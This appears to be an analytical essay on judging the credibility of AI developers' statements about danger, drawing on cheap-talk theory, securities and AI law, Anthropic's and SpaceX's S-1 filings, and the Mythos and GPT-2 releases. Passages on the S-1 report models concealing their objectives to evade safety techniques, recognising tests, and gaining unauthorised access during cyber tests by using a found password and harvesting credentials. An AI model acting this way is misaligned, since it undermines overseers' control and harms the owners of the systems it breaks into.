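A second audience can also spoil communication that would work in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose a firm would be honest with investors in private but always wants to scare a rival out of its market. Nobody can trust the firm's public statements if it cares more about how the rival responds. But if it cares more about how investors respond, it will be honest in public, and the rival will learn from what it says too.

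An AI developer might admit a weakness in its safeguards to an official in private but play it down where customers can hear. The private statement would then be better evidence of what the developer believes. But a claim to investors that the next model will be extraordinarily powerful might be more credible if made in public, because officials who could restrict the model would also hear it.

Sometimes a speaker does best by telling neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants to keep both. Each will stay if they think they have a reasonable chance, so the boss says nothing. A developer could have a similar motive for being vague about whether it would really slow down, if some investors would leave on hearing "yes" and some researchers would leave on hearing "no".

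The theory has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, adding a second listener changed what people communicated in the way the theory predicts, and most departures from the predictions faded as participants gained experience. But the theory's conclusions change if the speaker can prove a claim. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that mutual discipline then disappears, and that a speaker may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. So the bond-rating example helps interpret forecasts and statements of concern, but not test results that outsiders can check.

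### Anthropic's investors and talk of danger

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has talked about the dangers of AI to an audience that wanted to hear less about them. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026) reports that at a 2026 meeting with investors and advisers, a director suggested a charm offensive about benefits of AI such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to a person present. One fund manager who had met Anthropic wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone". Some existing investors complained privately that his support for regulation was hurting the company, but said they had little influence over him.

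If Amodei talked about danger only to impress the public, he would probably have been more relaxed about it in a private meeting with investors. He wasn't, which is some evidence that he means it, but limited evidence, because it rests on one person's account and Amodei may have thought a charm offensive would work less well. His concern also predates Anthropic, so he could not have invented it for the company's share sale. Weinberg and colleagues describe a speech he gave in Washington in November 2017, while he worked at OpenAI, in which he worried that people might be unable to oversee, or even follow, what a fast-moving AI system was doing.

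Investors can still affect how Amodei presents his views. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised him on governance, told Weinberg and colleagues that Anthropic's need to keep raising money gives investors "tremendous power". In August 2026, Amodei publicly disputed investor Gavin Baker's argument that he was too pessimistic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*, 2026). Amodei may not have changed his mind, since someone can expect large benefits and still fear a catastrophe. But someone who read only his reply to Baker might underestimate that fear.

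It is less clear that talk of danger hurt Anthropic much with investors. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Axios that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the round of meetings at which a company promotes its shares. If AI is dangerous, companies and governments may have to buy more of it to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky said not everyone saw it this way, and that some feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company.

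Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion, even though its S-1 warned of existential risks. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings did not put off enough investors to stop the sale, but it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic could have charged more without them.

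Officials and safety advocates did not reward Amodei consistently either. Senator Bernie Moreno called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). By late November the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). But the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules, such as limits on open-source models, that would entrench Anthropic's position. If they are right about the effect of those rules, the benefit of persuading officials could outweigh considerable complaints from investors.

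### Statements against interest

A statement is usually better evidence of belief when it hurts the speaker with an audience the speaker needs. Suppose an admission would upset investors, so an executive would make it with probability 0.3 if they believed it and 0.05 if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the executive believed it should move to about 86% after hearing the admission.

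The rule fails if the statement helps the speaker with another audience. If the same admission would also win favour with officials, the probabilities might rise to 0.4 and 0.25. The ratio would then fall to 1.6, and the reader should move only to about 62%, even though investors are just as upset as before. Before treating a statement as against interest, a reader should check whether the audience it was supposed to upset objected, and whether it might please any other audience in the table.

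In June 2026 Altman told CNBC that companies' concern about the cost of AI was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". This looks like an admission against interest, since OpenAI sells AI to companies, but doubts about corporate spending could also have hurt its rival Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) noted that he said it hours after Anthropic had filed to go public, and that companies were Anthropic's biggest customers. Nothing shows that Altman intended to hurt Anthropic, but the possibility makes his remark weaker evidence of candour.

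Outsiders could learn more from a developer that told investors one thing about danger and officials another, but they would need a record of both conversations. OpenAI's nearest comparison to the Anthropic case is a public statement, which all its audiences could hear. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September Altman said going public at that point would be "ill-advised" and agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow the pace of development. AI-related shares fell the following Monday. Altman's position could disappoint investors hoping to sell their OpenAI shares, so it has some weight as a statement against interest. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue earlier in the year, and OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait.

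This kind of suspicion can easily go too far. A slowdown might preserve Anthropic's lead, or it might give OpenAI time to catch up, so a critic can find a selfish motive whichever company calls for it. Finding a motive that would fit any statement does little to separate sincere speakers from insincere ones. Filling in the table before reading the statement works better, because the analyst doesn't yet have a statement to explain away.

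The wording of a call to slow down also affects how investors react to it. Anthropic's call in June applied only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors would not necessarily mind the calls in September, because the companies were not offering to stop buying computing power or training models. Investors have little reason to punish a company for promising to slow down only if its rivals promise the same, unless they expect the rivals to do so.

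## Weighing a statement by the penalty for saying it falsely

A company that would gain from misleading people may still tell the truth if a lie would cost more than it brought in. That cost depends heavily on the channel, the kind of document or occasion in which the company makes the statement. A rough measure of it is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose a false claim is worth $10 million to a company and the fine for it is $100 million. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the expected penalty is $5 million and lying still pays. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty rises to $20 million and the company should expect to lose money by lying.

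Outsiders rarely know these numbers, but they can get a fair idea from the law of which channels carry larger penalties for false statements. The law also exempts many statements, even in the most heavily regulated documents.

### Ranking the channels

The table runs from the cheapest place to say something false in the United States to the most costly.

| Channel | Main penalty for a falsehood | Why the penalty may never come |
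|---|---|---|
| Social media posts and podcasts | Fines or damages for securities fraud | Investors must prove intent or recklessness, and loose wording is easy to excuse |
| Blog posts | Fines or damages for securities fraud | Investors must prove intent or recklessness, though a reviewed text is harder to pass off as a slip |
| System cards | California fines of up to $1 million per violation | The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
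| Reports to officials | Up to five years in prison for knowingly false statements to federal officials, and fines under state AI laws | The public seldom sees the reports, so few people can spot an error |
| Securities filings | Damages to investors, who need not prove intent if the filing is an S-1 | Vague claims and sincere opinions mostly escape |
| Testimony under oath | Up to five years in prison for perjury | Prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the answer was false |

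Even a social media post can be expensive. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle the SEC's charges. Investors also sued over the tweet, but a jury found Musk not liable in 2023, even though the judge had already ruled that the tweet was untrue.

Testimony comes last in the table because the penalty falls on the speaker personally, and because a lawyer who has the documents can ask follow-up questions. But prosecutions are rare. The Justice Department investigated the tobacco executives over their 1994 testimony about nicotine and charged none of them with perjury. A company, as opposed to its executives, probably risks more from a false statement in an S-1 than from false testimony.

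### What securities law punishes

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. A fact is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

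Liability depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which for Anthropic was November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who paid the $83 offering price and later sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had a cause other than the false statement. The theoretical maximum is the full $81.3 billion raised in the offering, but buyers have nothing to claim while the price stays above $83.

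No regulator certifies the contents of a prospectus in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Section 11 liability makes reassurance in an S-1 more credible but does much less for warnings. If Anthropic understated a danger and the share price collapsed when the danger became known, buyers would have a claim. If it exaggerated a danger, buyers would have little basis for a claim, since the warning would have pushed the price down before they bought.

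Judges also dismiss legal claims based on puffery, meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. In a 2010 case about Cutera, a maker of medical lasers, the Ninth Circuit appeals court counted words such as "good" and "well-regarded" as puffery, calling them "feel good monikers". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter from Anthropic's founders in the S-1 that calls the company "a deeply values-driven organization". That phrase is puffery, so a reader has no more reason to trust it in an S-1 than in a job advertisement.

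Forecasts have less legal protection in an S-1 than in most other places. Since 1995, a safe harbour has shielded companies from investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings and companies that don't yet file public reports. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, so lawyers have another reason to include many of them. Anthropic can use the safe harbour for its future annual reports, so an optimistic forecast there will deserve slightly less trust than the same forecast in its S-1.

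Many statements about AI danger are opinions. The leading case on opinion statements is Omnicare, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. After the government sued over some of its dealings with drug makers, investors sued Omnicare. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company doesn't hold it, or if the company omits facts that readers would expect to hear about how it reached the opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has looked into the matter, so the statement may mislead if nobody consulted a lawyer. But the company need not report every doubt. In the Court's example, it could leave out that one junior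 lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic could write that it believes its safeguards are adequate without mentioning one researcher who disagrees, but it would be taking a serious risk if most of its evaluators disagreed. So an opinion in an S-1 is decent evidence that the people who signed the document hold it and that somebody checked, but poor evidence that the staff agree.

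A company takes less legal risk by saying nothing than by speaking. In Macquarie (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not told them how new limits on sulphur in shipping fuel would hurt its storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Not mentioning it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth. A developer that publishes no safety tests is therefore fairly safe from suits under that rule, but one that publishes only the tests its model passed, and implies there were no others, is not. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers leaving out facts that SEC rules require in a registration statement.

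The SEC has punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had falsely claimed to use clients' data in its machine-learning models. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for the shopping app Nate by telling investors that AI completed its users' purchases. According to prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of them, and contract workers completed them by hand. Nate was a private company, so a developer can face fraud charges without listing its shares. But both cases involved alleged misstatements of facts that someone inside the company could check. It would be much harder to prove that a developer didn't believe its next model might be dangerous.

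### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bans a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The law defines frontier developers by the computing power they use in training. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

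"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, so a false statement about job losses would not count.

SB 53's ban on false statements is unusual because it applies to any channel and covers both understating and exaggerating a danger. A chief executive's post could break it as easily as a system card could, and a false alarm now carries some legal risk in California. OpenAI's cybersecurity warning of December 2025 came three weeks before the law took effect.

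However, the ban has a wide exception for any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a proven violation would probably do more damage than the fine.

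SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. Large developers must describe their assessments of catastrophic risk, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can then sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

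Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, with the test results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary, so the most detailed account may go only to officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act itself, a developer that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $16.8 billion every quarter could be fined up to about $2 billion. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026.

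The penalties under SB 53 are largely untested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows how a developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by writing its commitments loosely.

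### What 93 pages of risk factors can show

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. By Ortutay's count, risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they total 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

The length of Anthropic's risk section is by itself weak evidence of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company loses almost nothing by adding a warning, but one it leaves out could feature in a lawsuit for years. The SEC has tried to discourage padding, but its rule requires only that a company with more than 15 pages of risk factors add a summary of up to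 two pages.

Anthropic begins its passage on existential risk by saying that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users don't take appropriate precautions. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the whole sentence, in which Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether it shares the concern. Strictly, the sentence would be true if one employee had once raised the matter. Six weeks earlier, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor had wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilisation, which they did by reporting what people had said.

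Mills called the filing "unusually candid" and wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in an offering document. There is a reasonable case that the filing was candid. Anthropic could have discussed only misuse and cyberattacks, which worry investors and sound less strange. It also admitted that competition might push its models' capabilities ahead of its safety measures, which is awkward for a company that markets itself on safety to tell new shareholders.

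Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the same document that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. The gap between the filing and other statements supports him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A reader who saw only the sentence quoted from the filing could not tell whether the company's leaders thought the chance was 25% or one in a million.

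Anthropic had little choice but to mention the risk of extinction. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, Hubinger, its alignment science lead, would be on record contradicting it. Suppose a company whose leaders feared extinction would include such a sentence with probability 0.98, and a company whose leaders did not fear it, but whose staff had talked about it for years, would include the sentence with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises a reader's probability that the leaders fear extinction from 50% to 52%.

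Another limit of liability is that securities law, as The State of AI observed, is based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. It can deter a company from hiding a flaw that might cause a bad cyberattack, because investors could sue afterwards, but not from understating the chance of extinction, because no investors would be left to sue.

In the insurance passage, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is about the size of the loss, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks such an incident is likely. A company could write it truthfully while thinking the incident almost impossible, just as insurers could not cover a large asteroid strike, however unlikely one is. It would be more useful to know what cover Anthropic asked for and what insurers quoted, since those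 figures would reflect somebody's estimate of the odds.

Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is mostly because an S-1 is meant to inform investors. In the passages Ortutay quotes, even a loss of control over AI matters because it "could adversely affect our business".

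### Sentences worth more than the list

Some sentences in the risk factors deserve much more weight, because they state specific facts about the present that Anthropic can check and that investors could later prove false. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) provide some evidence that markets treat such sentences differently. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, they used software to count how often companies' risk factors named particular organisations, places, dates and sums of money, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details.

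Nolan quotes Anthropic as writing in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company then warns that misaligned models could undermine this work, which is an ordinary statement of a possible risk. But the clause about what the models already do is a claim of fact, and the lawyers could have warned investors about the risk without the words "including our safety research". Suppose Anthropic would include those words with probability 0.3 if they were true and 0.01 if they were not. Their inclusion is then 30 times as likely if they are true, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 97%.

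According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in an August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software. It added that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the pace had doubled. The S-1 gives only the vaguer "a large and growing share" of code. Companies often write more loosely where the penalty is higher, so the August report is the better source for specifics, with the S-1 as confirmation of the general claim. Anthropic has since disclosed more in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI. The company also says it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

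Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The first claim is an embarrassing admission about existing models, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's staff have seen this happen. The warning is a forecast, and it could mean either that they expect a decline or only that they can't rule one out.

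Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a better source for how likely the company thinks a harm is. Its section headings state that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Although the legal penalty for a false statement is smaller than in an S-1, the report commits Anthropic to much more.

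The report also had an outside reviewer, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They said Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. But they called their review "relatively lightweight", and because they worked only from the report, they could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together but couldn't check whether it had described its tests correctly.

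Two more admissions in the S-1 describe things that have already happened. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to build chemical or biological weapons, and that people "have been" able to get past its safeguards. It also disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information.

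The lawyers had a reason to include some of this, so it is not all voluntary candour. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to proceed with a suit against Facebook because the company had warned that misuse of its users' data could hurt its business when, they said, the misuse had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without a ruling. A company in California that has had an incident therefore takes a legal risk if it describes such incidents as merely possible.

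Anthropic had already described all four incidents on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, then discovered that it had missed a fourth. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. According to Anthropic, all four came from tests by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Repeating this account in the S-1 gave investors a right to sue if it was materially wrong. That makes the account more credible, but readers can infer little from it about what else Anthropic knows.

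Readers will soon be better able to separate what Anthropic volunteered from what officials asked for. The SEC's staff usually comment on a draft registration statement, and the SEC publishes the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. A sentence that Anthropic added at the staff's request is still good evidence that its content is true, but not that the company was eager to say it.

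### SpaceX's filing, which covers xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and filed its S-1 a few months before Anthropic did. By Ortutay's count, SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, and they covered rockets and satellites as well as AI.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes AI risks that are mostly legal and near-term. The company says that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It reports that authorities in the United States and abroad are investigating allegations that people used its AI products to make sexualised images of children and nonconsensual images of adults. It names inquiries by Ireland's data protection regulator and the US Federal Trade Commission, and says it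 has already lost access to some markets. It mentions the California and New York safety laws chiefly as burdens that could delay or halt new products.

These are specific present-tense facts, and they pass the same test as Anthropic's best sentences. They show that SpaceX knew of the complaints and was still offering the modes, but not how likely its executives thought a large penalty was.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. US accounting rules require a company to set money aside for a lawsuit when it judges a loss probable and can estimate the amount, so a reserve shows that the company expects a loss, which a risk factor does not. However, only some of the $530 million could relate to Grok, and the article gives no breakdown.

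The contrast with Anthropic on extinction is harder to interpret. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far, SpaceX's lawyers faced the same liability and did not think they needed similar language. So fear of lawsuits does not force every AI developer to mention extinction, which makes Anthropic's decision to do so look slightly more meaningful. But Musk has put the chance of AI ending humanity at around 10% or 20%, and SpaceX's filing has no comparable warning. Someone who took each S-1 as a guide to its chief executive's fears would conclude that Amodei worries about extinction and Musk does not, even though their public estimates overlap. The companies' businesses explain the difference at least as well as a difference in belief would. AI is all that Anthropic sells but only one of SpaceX's three segments, and Anthropic has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously.

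## Reading a danger warning that also advertises capability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and warned that the fallout "could be severe".

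Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for giving defenders a head start. Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model so they could look for flaws in their systems. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

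The warning was also good publicity. The same announcement reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap" in its benchmark results. Amazon Web Services, which offered the model to approved customers, called it Anthropic's "most advanced AI model to date" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Within a week, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (2026) described an industrywide panic, although one security veteran thought that fixing flaws was a bigger problem than finding them.

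### What outsiders could check about Mythos

Anyone with the right skills could examine three of the flaws immediately, because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The announcement included the FFmpeg flaw as one of its three examples, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in a technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that it was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit.

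Most of the other flaws had to stay secret because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of those Anthropic had found, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this by publishing hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later gets the document can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The team promised to reveal each report within 135 days of telling the maintainer about the flaw. Outsiders could then use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had those reports on April 7, but not that it had thousands more.

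The claim of thousands of flaws rested on a sample of 198 reports reviewed by security contractors hired by Anthropic. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If the remaining reports were similar, Carlini and colleagues wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic's process was to send contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 may not have been typical.

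Anthropic's more dramatic claim was that Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working methods of attack, 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview could not repeat the experiment.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders,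 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the capabilities were not just hype. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of skill at building exploits, it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's skill at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring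 data, and raised four false alarms.

These results make it unlikely that Anthropic's evaluators privately thought the model was ordinary. They had watched it build the exploits, and independent testers later saw something similar. It is less clear what Anthropic's leaders believed would happen if they released the model, since outsiders could not test the effects of a release while the model stayed restricted.

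### Altman's objection

Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing," according to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). He made the remark in an interview on the technology podcast Core Memory, in the April 21 episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026).

Altman's remark is poor evidence about Anthropic's beliefs. He runs Anthropic's main rival and had a reason to belittle Mythos whether or not he thought the danger was real. OpenAI had itself warned in December that its upcoming models might reach "high" cyber capability. About two weeks after the interview, it announced a limited preview of its own security model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

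But Altman might have sincerely thought Anthropic's restrictions were excessive. Neowin pointed out that OpenAI had been more open with an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered to thousands of developers in April. His phrase was also about how Anthropic had presented the danger, which could be real even if Anthropic was using it for marketing.

### GPT-2, the earlier case

OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but held back the full version for fear of malicious use. It first released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then progressively larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits.

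OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but people surveyed by Cornell University rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version half its size (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). Other organisations had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other researchers an example of a complete staged release.

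Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

Years later, OpenAI described the GPT-2 decision as an instance of "outsized caution" in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history". Brundage thought the new account nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate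 danger. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI looking silly should not be the only lesson drawn from GPT-2.

The lack of misuse does not show that OpenAI was insincere. It also does not show that the caution worked, since people could soon get larger models elsewhere. Clark's explanation suggests that staff may restrict a fairly harmless model because they sincerely fear later ones and want practice. Comparisons with Mythos should also account for a difference in evidence, since OpenAI was worried in 2019 about uses that people might find for GPT-2, while Anthropic had working exploits when it announced Mythos.

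### The case that warnings are promotion

Most buyers would discount an advertisement claiming that a product outperforms nearly every human expert, but journalists report the same claim as news when a company presents it as a warning. Restricting the product makes it seem more valuable and stops ordinary customers from discovering its faults. Critics who make this argument need only show that Anthropic chose the most alarming true things to say and said them when it wanted attention, not that it lied.

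Glasswing also introduced Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest buyers of technology. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it would pay only for the computing power participants used.

Warnings may also lead to rules that favour established companies. A safety report takes roughly as much work for a developer with a hundred customers as for one with a million, so the burden is greater for a small company. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology" and that governments should help them keep it, a policy that would benefit American developers. But it did not ask for licences or other barriers to new companies, and California's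 SB 53 applies some of its main requirements only to large developers.

### The case that warnings are sincere

Fear of advanced AI predates the companies that now warn about it. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had not yet co-founded OpenAI, so he was not trying to sell its models. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" that these concerns were a corporate publicity stunt, because they go back decades. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

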